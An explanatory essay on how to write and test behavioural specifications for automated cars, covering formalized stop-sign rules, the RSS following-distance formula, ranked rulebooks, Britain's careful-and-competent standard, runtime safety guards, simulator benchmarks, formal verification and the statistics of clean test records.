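Anyone who wants to judge a car by its behavior has to decide beforehand what it should do. A behavioral specification is a checkable statement of what the car must and must not do, however its software works. Traffic law isn't detailed enough to serve as one, because legislators wrote it for human drivers and left many details to police officers and judges. A program can't check ten thousand recorded approaches to a stop sign without those details, so whoever writes the specification has to make policy by supplying them.

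### One stop sign in measurable terms

*Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) quotes Rule 171 of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road. The rule requires drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign and a solid white line, and to wait for a safe gap before moving off. Any driver understands this, but a program that marks each approach as pass or fail needs more detail.

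| To be measured | What the rule leaves open | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Which part of the car counts, and how far back it may stop | Front bumper, no more than 3 m before the line |
| Speed | How slow counts as stopped, since sensors rarely read exactly zero | Below 0.1 m/s |
| Duration | Any minimum time | 1 second |
| Safe gap | How much the car may inconvenience cross traffic | No crossing car has to brake harder than 2 m/s² |
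| Exceptions | A police officer waving traffic on, or an ambulance behind | The officer's signal overrides the sign |

The answers in the right-hand column are only examples, and changing one can change whether a whole fleet passes. If "stopped" means moving slower than 0.1 m/s, nearly every human driver fails, judging by Tesla's figure that 0.5 percent of people fully stop. With a threshold of 6 mph, the rolling stops behind recall 22V-037 would have passed.

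Published specifications contain choices like these, so they deserve a close reading. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) includes a catalogue of 25 machine-checkable rules. A car breaks the stop sign rule if it is within 5 m of the sign and moving faster than 0.5 m/s, about 1 mph. A car that creeps through at 0.4 m/s complies without stopping. A car that brakes smoothly at 2 m/s² to a halt beside the sign is still moving at about 4.5 m/s when it is 5 m away, so it breaks the rule unless the conditions for applying the rule exclude the approach. The catalogue also has entries for turn signals and lane selection that no car can break, because they are advisory, so the number of rules in a specification is a poor measure of how much it demands.

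### The same rule in temporal logic

Researchers often write traffic rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". The common ones are "always", "eventually" and "until". *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives examples such as "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left". A computer can check a recorded drive against a rule written this way without further judgment.

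*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) formalizes a rule in two steps. Codification turns the rule into a logical formula, with a premise that describes the situation and a conclusion that states what the car must do. Concretization then defines each term, using numbers like 0.1 m/s. Exceptions can go into the premise. For example, if there is a stop sign and no officer is waving the car on, the car must stop.

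Mistakes can enter at either step. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* paraphrases Rule 171 as a duty to stop at the junction until there is a safe gap. An engineer might translate that directly:

always (stop sign → (standing still until safe gap))

In the standard definition, "A until B" is already true if B holds at the start. A formula requiring a car to stay stopped until it has a safe gap therefore allows a rolling stop at an empty junction, because the gap is already there when the car arrives. The Highway Code has no such exception.

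A better version would forbid the car to cross the line until it has stood still for a second and there is a safe gap. But a car that stops and never moves again satisfies that version. The specification also has to require the car to move on, preferably within a stated time, because a requirement to move "eventually" sets no deadline.

### A following distance anyone can calculate

Some duties have no sign or painted line to measure from. Drivers must leave enough room to the car in front, and how much is enough depends on what both cars might do next. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of formulas for such duties called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and self-driving technology. They started from five common-sense rules:

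- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right-of-way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they imagine a bad moment. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car takes time to respond and may still be speeding up while it does. It then brakes, but only at a rate it can be counted on to reach. The smallest safe gap, d, is the one that leaves the cars just short of touching when both have stopped:

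d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

- v₁ is the rear car's speed and v₂ is the front car's speed.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b₁ is the least the rear car will brake after responding.
- b₂ is the most the front car might brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

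For example, one car follows another, both travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at its minimum rate of 4 m/s². It covers 10 + 0.25 m while responding, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 21² / 8 = 55.1 m to stop. The front car brakes at its maximum rate of 8 m/s² and stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m.

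Now suppose the rear car can be counted on to brake at 6 m/s². Its braking distance falls to 21² / 12 = 36.75 m, and the safe gap to 22 m. With the same formula, road and speeds, the car may now follow 1.1 seconds behind instead of 2. The public therefore learns little from a developer's announcement that its cars comply with RSS unless the developer also publishes the numbers it used in the formula.

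The gap also depends on the front car's braking. If b₂ is infinite, the last term vanishes and the gap grows to about 65 m, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption. They argue that regulators should set reasonable values, which may differ for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving, which underlies such choices, as fundamentally social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

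Once the numbers are fixed, the model guarantees that a car that keeps the safe gap, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, will never hit the car in front as long as the model's assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this for motion along the lane, checked with theorem-proving software. The proof is about the model, so it does not cover sensor errors. If the sensors measure the distance to the car in front as 45 m when it is 35 m, the car will follow too closely while its calculation shows a comfortable margin.

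RSS is designed to apply however a car's software works, so an outsider needs only measured speeds and gaps to check a car against the formula.

### What the car may assume about others

The figure for the front car's hardest braking is an assumption about someone else's behavior. A published standard, IEEE 2846-2022, lists the minimum assumptions of this kind that an ADS should consider. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, explain that these assumptions depend on the situation. The only one required for a car following another is a limit on how hard the leader brakes, while they list nine limits for a pedestrian crossing where there is no crosswalk, including limits on speed, acceleration and changes of direction. Each limit should cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", which again leaves someone to choose a number.

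Certad and colleagues tried to get the numbers from real traffic. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, and took the most extreme value they found in each situation. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle in front never braked harder than about 2.0 m/s².

That figure would be dangerous in the following-distance formula. At 20 m/s it implies that the front car needs about 100 m to stop, so the required gap shrinks to zero. The proof also stops applying, because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is obliged to. Nobody on the campus needed an emergency stop in those three hours, so the data could not show how hard such a stop would be. When a developer says its assumptions come from real driving, the public has reason to ask how much driving that was and whether anything went wrong during it.

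IEEE 2846 also covers only what a car may expect of other road users. A pedestrian at the curb mostly needs to know what to expect of the car, and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes specifying that separately.

### When two rules conflict

Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane and there is a solid line to its left. The car must cross the line to pass with enough room. If the specification forbids both crossing the line and passing too close, the car is stuck behind the truck.

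In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed ranking the rules. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company that used the method in its cars. In a rulebook, each rule gives every outcome a score, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed limit rule could count the seconds spent above the limit, so a car with a good reason to speed would still do so as briefly as possible. With a complete ranking, the car compares its options on the highest-ranked rule and moves to the next one only to break a tie.

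Applied to the truck, and simplified to scores of 0 and 1, their example looks like this:

| Option | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line just far enough | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swing out wide | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The highest-ranked rule here is not to be blocked, so the car can't stay put. If clearance ranks next, the car crosses the line, and it takes the smaller of the two detours because the lowest rule favors a short path. If keeping to the lane ranks above clearance, the car stays in its lane and squeezes past. A cyclist standing beside the truck would want to know which order the car uses, because the second leaves less room. Censi and colleagues ran both orders on their planning software and got these two paths.

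If the truck fills the whole lane, the car can't squeeze past. It crosses the line only if the rules rank being blocked as worse than crossing, and otherwise waits until the truck moves. This is the same problem as the double-parked car in the 2016 federal policy, and the ranking puts the answer in writing, where people can argue about it. A complete rulebook would rank a rule against collisions above all of these, so the car would not pull out in front of oncoming traffic.

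Rankings can also contain choices that many people would dispute. In another of the nuTonomy experiments, the car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead, one in the opposite lane and one coming the wrong way in its own. The car cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down and the expected impact is gentler. If avoiding blame ranks higher, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Few people would guess from a phrase like "liability-aware" that the car might accept a harder crash to avoid being at fault. Lower speeds make such choices less pressing, as Streetsblog USA's *Will U.S. DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safer* (2016) noted when the federal policy came out.

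A realistic rulebook is long but manageable. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. Countries could share much of it. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) wrote automatic checkers for 34 Russian traffic signs and found signs with the same meaning for 84 percent of them in France, 97 percent in the UK and all of them in Turkey.

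No ranking of the rules will match everyone's judgment. *ScenicRules* (2026) compares a ranked rulebook with people's judgments of which of two maneuvers is better, and cites a median agreement of roughly 84 percent between individual judges and the group's preference. Even a rulebook that always matched the majority would differ from a typical person's judgment in about one comparison out of six.

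### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a much more open-ended standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write a statement of safety principles designed to make authorized cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026 it published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), with ten principles. Under the one that covers stop signs, cars should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including signs and road markings. Others cover hazards, weather, predictable behavior, emergency services and people most at risk in a collision. The draft contains no speeds, distances or durations.

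An open standard covers hazards that no one wrote a rule for. A careful and competent driver slows down for a flooded road or a mattress in the lane. The standard can also fault a car that meets every numerical threshold but still drives badly. But two honest assessors could disagree about whether a careful driver would have waited longer than half a second at a stop sign, and the developer would not know in advance which of them would assess its car. The Act leaves room for judgment too, because it counts a car as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is "acceptably low".

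Agencies are already making the phrase "careful and competent driver" more concrete. Britain's driving test agency has worked with the vehicle approval authority to turn the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. These definitions are more specific than a general principle but less exact than a formula, and they resemble the driving license comparison in the International Transport Forum's report.

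The British government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one, mainly because the small early deployments will not produce enough data to show whether a car has met the target. It also left explainability out of the principles because it thought other parts of the regulations could handle it better.

### Who sets the numbers

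The engineers who invented these methods wanted regulators to make some of the choices. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted them to set the parameters of RSS. Censi and colleagues wanted national or global regulation to set the rankings that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate, and left the rest to manufacturers. Neither proposal explains how that debate would work.

Britain offers a partial example. Anyone could respond to the 2026 consultation, and the government told people they did not need technical expertise. It closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government had also commissioned research, *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, which included six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported "careful and competent", and supported it more once they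 understood that it meant better than the average driver, though they often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behavior, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in terms of statistics.

The consultation asked whether people agreed with each principle and what was missing, but not about details such as how long a car should pause at a stop sign or how much room it should leave a cyclist. The government plans a later consultation on the authorization process, which may cover such details. If they end up only in an agency's assessment manual, the public will have commented only on the principles, which decide the fewest cases.

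In the United States, NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) argues that the standards should cover exceptional situations as well as ordinary driving. He also wants a plain-language "safety contract" that tells people how robotaxis behave around school buses, blocked lanes, cyclists and emergency crews. He does not think regulators need every line of the software. The contract would be more useful if each promise were tied to a measurable rule, because otherwise it is hard to tell when a company has broken one.

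### Enforcing part of the specification in the car

A runtime guard can also enforce part of a specification while the car is driving. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built for TransFuser v6, an existing end-to-end network, without retraining the network.

The network proposes a steering command and a number between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle). The guard then works in three steps, which the researchers call read, reason and restrict. It reads radar data and information the network has already produced, including detected objects, an overhead map of the scene and the planned path. Five handwritten rules turn this into limits on the command. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. If the proposed command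 breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command within the limits. Otherwise it changes nothing.

For a red light, the rule calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop at the line, √(2bd), where b is the braking rate and d is the distance left. With 20 m to go and braking of 4 m/s², that speed is 12.6 m/s. A car doing 15 m/s is too fast, so the guard applies the brakes even if the network's output was to accelerate, and leaves the steering alone. If the network's confidence that the light is red is low, the guard restricts the car less. How far low confidence should weaken the braking is another policy choice that would be easy to miss.

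The researchers tested the guard in simulation on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard on the same road, but one used familiar objects and the other unfamiliar ones. With the guard, the car completed 81.3 percent of the unfamiliar routes cleanly, up from 70.7 percent. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes, and vehicle collisions from 4.7 to 3.3 percent. On the familiar routes, where the network already drove well, clean completions fell from 93.3 to 92.3 percent.

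This also slowed the car. Violations for driving too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 percent, and more routes ran out of time. The researchers argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop differently from a crash. That is fair on a test route, but a car that stops in front of an ambulance also does harm. The comparison has a small weakness, because the scores without the guard came from a public leaderboard and the scores with it came from the researchers' own runs. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance.

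A guard like this gets most of its information from the network it is supposed to check, so if the network misses a red light, the guard never applies the red-light rule. The radar gives the guard some independence, and in one test the guard stopped the car for an object that the network did not recognize. But the guard cannot plan a better route. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, no allowed command was left, so the guard stopped the car.

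People outside the company can read a guard's rules, as they could read Tesla's seven conditions. Because each intervention has a known cause, a log would also show how often the guard stopped the network from driving through a red light, including the times when no incident followed.

### Do specifications bring hand-coded rules back?

Developers moved to learned driving partly because they could not write good rules for everything, so asking for 200 rules again may seem perverse. The objection holds for runtime guards, which consist of hand-coded rules, though far fewer than a full driving program needs.

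A specification for judging the car is less demanding than one for driving it. It only has to define what counts as a bad stop, while the network works out how to make a good one, adjusting for slope, traffic and worn paint. Censi and colleagues deliberately specified only what an observer can measure from outside, and left the rest to the implementation.

Engineers can also use a specification to train the network. Smirnova and colleagues tested this in simulation with their 34 sign rules. They counted a run as successful only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Standard planners succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0 percent of runs. With explicit constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, the same planners succeeded in 64 to 80 percent. The researchers then trained one learned planner on successful runs by the constrained planners. Its success rate rose from 5.9 to 72.3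 percent, with no handwritten constraint active while it drove. When they hid the identity of the signs in a subset of the tests, its success rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent, so it was responding to the signs.

The standard planners' low scores are less damning than they look, because the planners had no explicit access to the sign rules. Even the best of them, a hand-coded program for following other cars, scored low, and it had no rules about signs either. The planners received the signs as data rather than having to recognize them in camera images, so a real car would probably do worse.

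Training a driving model with rules still involves policy choices. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns parts of the Highway Code into checks for training a driving model. Its safe stopping distance is a base distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. If the factor is 1.5 for fog and 2 for a wet road, the safe distance in fog on a wet road is twice the base distance. Multiplying the two factors would make it three times the base distance. The Highway Code does not settle which method is right, and someone reading the trained weights would never find the choice.

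### Situations nobody wrote down

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argued that any set of rules is incomplete because cars keep meeting freak accidents and new road designs. He called adding a rule for each new case "somewhat futile". He also noted that someone would need absolute moral authority to decide what is right in every situation on the road.

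He was writing about rules as a complete ethical system for a car that has to choose how to crash. A specification for judging cars can be useful despite its gaps, as traffic law is. Rulebooks also reduce the problem a little, because they rank outcomes even when every option breaks some rule. But gaps remain where people most want reassurance. Even the 34 checkers in *TrafficSignBench* leave out signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, and the tests do not systematically combine several rules.

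Tsipursky suggests specifying what the car does when it meets something unfamiliar, without listing every possible case. The car should recognize that it is outside its normal range, take a safe default action and let authorized people intervene. Remote operators who help a stuck car should have defined powers, and the company should log what they do. An inspector could test most of this, for example by having an officer wave the car through a red light.

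Recognizing unfamiliar scenes is the weak point, because a network can misread them without any sign of doubt. In one of the guard tests, the network took a painted wall for open road. The default action needs thought too. Stopping is usually the safe choice for the people in the car, but in July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. A specification that only required an uncertain car to stop would allow it to block a fire engine.

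## Testing the car in chosen situations

Once a specification defines what it means to run a red light, testers can find out whether a car does it. They can't try every red light in every kind of weather, so they pick scenarios, which are traffic situations described by the road layout, the other road users and their movements. A developer can get a better result by improving the car or by picking easier scenarios, and an outsider who sees only the pass rate can't tell which the developer did.

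### From one red light to a million cases

Suppose a city wants to know whether a car stops when the light ahead turns red. The testers start by describing the situation in words: the car is driving toward an intersection, and the signal changes from green to yellow to red. Then they list what can vary and give each item a range. A modest list has six parameters:

- the car's speed
- its distance from the stop line when the yellow light appears
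- the height of the sun
- the amount of rain
- the gap to the car in front
- how much of the signal a parked truck hides

Six parameters with ten values each give one million cases. At 30 seconds per case, testing them all would take 347 days of continuous driving. A developer running a hundred simulations in parallel could finish in three and a half days, but would have to start again whenever it retrained the network. Adding four more parameters, such as a cyclist's position and speed, the slope of the road and dirt on the lens, raises the total to ten billion cases and about 9,500 years of driving.

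Testers run only a small share of the possible cases, and spacing them evenly is wasteful. A car traveling at 15 m/s (34 mph) and braking at 4 m/s² needs 28 m to stop. It can stop easily if the light turns yellow when it is 90 m from the line, but it can't stop in time from 10 m. The informative cases are around 30 or 40 m, where a slightly late decision puts the car over the line.

The range of conditions tested deserves as much attention as the choice of situations, since a test with nothing heavier than drizzle gives no information about storms. AMCI Testing, an independent evaluator, drove a Tesla with FSD for 1,000 miles and found dramatic improvements in how the software controls the car. But it listed driving in severe weather among the capabilities that nobody had validated, according to CCJ's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (2026).

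The testers then run the cases and score them against the specification. A score should include the margin as well as pass or fail. A car that always stops 10 cm before the line passes every case, but it could cross the line on a road more slippery than those tested.

Testers can run a case in simulation, on a closed track or on a public road. The International Transport Forum ranks these in order of increasing realism and decreasing control. In a simulator, testers can move a truck by a centimeter and repeat the run. On a track, they can use the real car and its brakes, but if the case needs low sun, they have to wait for it. On a public road everything is real, so testers can't responsibly send a child out in front of the car.

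### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The cheapest tests use recordings. In an open-loop test, the network receives recorded sensor data, and testers compare its planned path with what the human driver did. The plan has no effect on the next image. For example, a researcher can download a network's weights and run them on recorded approaches to red lights. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next. If it brakes late, it approaches the stop line faster and has less room to correct the mistake.

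Guan and colleagues explain why a network can do well in one kind of test and badly in the other. In an open-loop test, the network only encounters positions that a human driver got into, never the ones its own errors would lead to. A common open-loop score is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one, so a network loses points for stopping two meters earlier than the human did, even if that is just as safe.

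Open-loop tests also allow shortcuts. Guan and colleagues cite research showing that models can score well by relying on the car's own recent motion instead of the camera images. If a clip begins with the human driver already braking for a red light, a network can predict the stop without detecting the light.

Some benchmarks fall between measuring a planned path's distance from a recorded one and closed-loop testing, in which the network actually drives. NAVSIM scores planned paths on real recordings for safety and progress, but the other road users keep to their recorded movements whatever the car does. According to Guan and colleagues, scores of this kind predict closed-loop results better than distance from the recorded path does, though some models still rank differently. They recommend using at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. A developer's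 claim that its network agrees with human drivers 99 percent of the time may come from a test in which the network was not driving.

### Checking the simulator

Most closed-loop testing takes place in simulators, because nobody can stage thousands of approaches on a track. The results are useful only if the simulator resembles the road in the ways that affect the car's driving. Testers can check this, for example, by driving fifty approaches to a red light on a track, rebuilding them in the simulator, and comparing where the car begins to brake and where it stops. If the real car stops 3 m later on wet asphalt than the simulated one, the simulation is inaccurate.

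The comparison should use cases that the engineers did not use to adjust the simulator. It should also include some where the real car fails, because a simulator that has only reproduced successes may not reveal failures.

A simulator can look realistic and still be a poor test. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, needed adjustable fog to test small steering networks in the CARLA simulator. A standard fog formula matched CARLA's own foggy images fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 on the road area, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so they abandoned the formula. Both kinds of fog were artificial, and real fog may differ from either. A simulator should be judged by whether the network drives the same way in it as on real roads, and a simulator that passes with one version of a network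 may fail with the next.

Making tests repeatable also takes work. CARLA runs on a game engine designed for smooth graphics, not for reproducing a lap exactly. Ghalan and colleagues had to keep every time step the same length, make sure each steering command took effect at the intended moment, and turn off background loading of texture detail. An inspector could ask a developer to run the same case three times and see whether the results agree.

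### A hundred new scenarios

Researchers often compare end-to-end networks on Bench2Drive, a public set of closed-loop test routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score, out of 100, is based on how much of a route the car completes, with penalties for infractions. The reported scores for two publicly available networks, LEAD and SimLingo, are 94.70 and 85.07, so the benchmark might seem nearly solved.

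In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) kept the simulator and the driving score but added 100 scenarios with other hazards. In 75 of them the car has to get through a work zone, in 10 it meets jaywalking pedestrians, and in 15 someone is hidden from view, such as a child behind a stationary bus. They tested LEAD and SimLingo without retraining either one, in towns that were among those in the networks' training data. LEAD uses TransFuser v6, the network to which Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added their runtime guard, and has cameras, radar and laser sensors. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model that uses only cameras.

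| Measure | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, Bench2Drive | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Driving score, Safe2Drive | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Success rate, Bench2Drive | 82.10% | 67.27% |
| Success rate, Safe2Drive | 37% | 48% |
| Safe2Drive routes with a collision | 43% | 45% |
| Safe2Drive score after extra safety penalties | 36.88 | 37.58 |
| Share of driving that was smooth | 0.321 | 0.406 |
| SafeDriving Score | 11.85 | 15.27 |

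The SafeDriving Score in the last row is the researchers' own measure, which adds penalties to the ordinary driving score. Hitting a traffic cone halves a route's score, a collision without any slowing beforehand reduces it by a fifth, and drifting out of position reduces it by less. The researchers then multiply the average score across routes by the share of short stretches in which the car accelerated, braked and turned smoothly.

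That last step, the smoothness factor, accounts for most of the drop. It lowers LEAD's score by about 25 points, while the extra safety penalties lower it by only about 3, from 39.95 to 36.88. A car that completed every route without an infraction but drove smoothly only a third of the time would score about 33. Sahu and colleagues give no SafeDriving Score for the original Bench2Drive routes, so 11.85 and 15.27 have no baseline, and the drop in the ordinary driving score is more informative.

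Even that score depends on the mix of scenarios. The two networks are almost level overall, but SimLingo did much better than LEAD in the scenarios with hidden people (69.71 against 43.66) and worse in the work zones (33.29 against 39.11). If the three kinds of hazard counted equally, SimLingo would lead by about 53 to 41. The researchers chose to make three-quarters of the scenarios work zones, and someone who cared mainly about pedestrians could reasonably weight the scenarios differently.

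The networks also ran red lights, LEAD on three routes and SimLingo on six. Seven of these nine routes were in clear daylight, so Sahu and colleagues suggest that the networks have trouble deciding how to respond to a signal rather than seeing it. They may be right, but the evidence is thin because each route had only one type of weather and the researchers counted routes rather than red lights. The cars may have met more red lights on the clear-weather routes.

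In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD's cameras picked up the child 1.2 seconds before the collision. The car alternated between braking and accelerating, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo had 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 35.9 km/h. A car at that speed covers about 6.5 m in 0.65 seconds and needs at least 6 m to stop, even if it brakes very hard immediately. SimLingo should have braked anyway, but its bigger mistake was probably approaching so fast in such poor visibility. A score that recorded only the collision would not show that mistake.

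Both networks are research models trained for CARLA, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a Tesla or a Waymo taxi would fail in a work zone. Commercial developers have far more real driving to train on, and some add runtime guards. The results are still a reason not to rely on a high score on any fixed set of scenarios. When somebody else chose the hazards, both networks lost about half their score or more, even though the towns were familiar and the scoring rules were the same. A regulator could test a commercial system the same way, by having an outside group write a hundred scenarios and comparing the results with the developer's own.

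### Between two tested conditions

Gaps also exist within a single scenario. A car might stay in its lane in clear air and in thick fog, but not in thin fog that nobody tested. Ghalan and colleagues looked for such gaps with formal verification, which uses mathematics to determine what a network can do across a range of inputs without testing each one.

The networks were small and only steered, while other software held the speed at 20 mph. The car drove on two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway and an urban arterial with tighter corners. For each road, one network learned only from images in clear weather, and another learned from images in clear weather, in fog, at night and in low sun. The car failed if any part of it left the lane, so it could drift up to 0.67 m from the center.

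At many points along the road, the researchers took a clear image and an image in, say, fog from exactly the same camera position. They then defined all the blends between the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the fog is at full strength. An ordinary test covers only these two ends. The researchers instead put the whole range of s through the network, calculating upper and lower limits at each layer. This gives a range that the network's steering can't leave, which may be wider than necessary but is never too narrow. They split s into 16 parts to tighten the steering range.

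Each result is the average change in steering along the road, divided by the largest lasting error that would keep the car in its lane. A result between −1 and 1 is within tolerance. On the arterial road, the network trained only on clear images was within tolerance at full fog (0.69) and full low sun (0.37), but outside it at intermediate levels of each. Its worst result was 1.01 for fog, at s = 0.41, and 1.87 for low sun, at s = 0.60.

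This is less of a success than it sounds. When the researchers simulated driving with this network in full fog and in full low sun, it left the lane on every lap, so ordinary testing had already caught both problems. The calculation at full strength would have missed them. Nobody drove the car at the intermediate strengths, and the researchers call their evidence for failures there preliminary. A blend also differs somewhat from thin fog, which hides distant objects but leaves near ones clear.

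The calculation agreed with the simulated driving in 10 of the 12 comparisons that could have gone either way. All six on the highway agreed, but the researchers had used the highway to set one of the constants in their method. On the arterial road, four of six agreed. In the other two, the network trained on all four conditions drove safely through fog and at night but failed the calculation, which allows the fog or darkness to vary from point to point in the most harmful way. With 133 points and ten possible strengths at each, there are 10¹³³ such combinations. No test program could drive them all, but the calculation takes only a few minutes on one graphics processor.

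The method is far from ready for a commercial car. The largest of the four networks has about 100,000 artificial neurons, and the computation required grows with network size. The method also requires the network's weights, so a regulator who has only the finished car cannot use it.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Testers can use a scenario to look for failures or to estimate how common they are, and each purpose requires a different way of choosing cases. To look for failures, a search program runs one case, measures the margin, and changes the parameters to try to shrink it. If the car stops closer to the line when the sun is lower, the program lowers the sun again and might also add rain. A search like this might find 200 failures in 1,000 runs. Engineers can study those failures, but the 20 percent rate doesn't show how often the car runs red lights, because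 the program favored cases where the car was more likely to fail.

To estimate a failure rate, testers have to sample cases about as often as they occur on the road, or correct for the difference afterward. Suppose low sun makes up 1 percent of real approaches but half of a 1,000-run test. The car fails 50 of the 500 low-sun runs and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 5 percent. Weighting each condition by how common it is gives 0.01 × 10 percent, or 0.1 percent. To get that figure, testers have to assume that the car never fails in ordinary light, which 500 runs without a failure don't prove.

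Some failures are hard to find with either random testing or a search program. The International Transport Forum describes an experiment in which a model had been trained to classify stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a yellow sticky note on them. It recognized other stop signs reliably. Random testing would almost never include the sticky note, and a search program would find the failure only if someone had thought to include objects stuck to signs among its parameters.

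### What a clean record proves

A car that stops at every red light in a test could still have a true failure rate above zero. A short calculation called the rule of three gives an upper limit on that rate.

Let p be the probability that the car runs the light on any one approach. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

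(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So the 95 percent upper limit is

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean runs, the limit, meaning the worst violation rate that fits comfortably with the test, is 3/300, or 1 percent. A car that runs one red light in a hundred still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 runs without a mistake. After 30,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet 50 red lights a day makes 50,000 approaches daily, so even this longer test would not rule out five violations a day. Ruling out a rate of one in 50,000, or one violation a day across the fleet, would take 150,000 clean runs. The car's actual rate may be much lower than the limit.

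The rule works only if the runs are independent and representative of real driving, and chosen scenarios are usually neither. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 300 intersections with 100 variations each. If the car's mistakes depend mainly on the intersection, for example because of an oddly placed signal, the runs provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones would. The testers can then conclude at most that the car probably has trouble at fewer than 1 percent of such intersections. In a perfectly repeatable simulator, running an identical case again adds no information.

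Real failures do cluster like this. In a 100-day road test of FSD at the University of Queensland (2026), the car often drove with a precision that people would find hard to match, but it weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge in the researcher's neighborhood. Even a thousand drives elsewhere would not have revealed this problem, while testing only at the bridge would have made the car look much worse than it was overall.

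The test cases don't represent everyday driving, because somebody picked them. A hard test gives a conservative estimate of everyday risk only if the situations testers consider hard are also hard for the network being tested. LEAD's three red-light violations in Safe2Drive all happened in clear daylight, which few people would have picked as the difficult condition. An upper bound from the rule of three therefore means little unless the developer explains how it selected the runs.

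### When the developer knows the test in advance

The rule also does not hold if the developer fixes each failure and reruns the same cases until the car passes them all. This process selects a network for passing those cases and is bound to produce a clean record eventually. In machine learning this is called overfitting, which means the network does well on familiar examples and worse on new ones.

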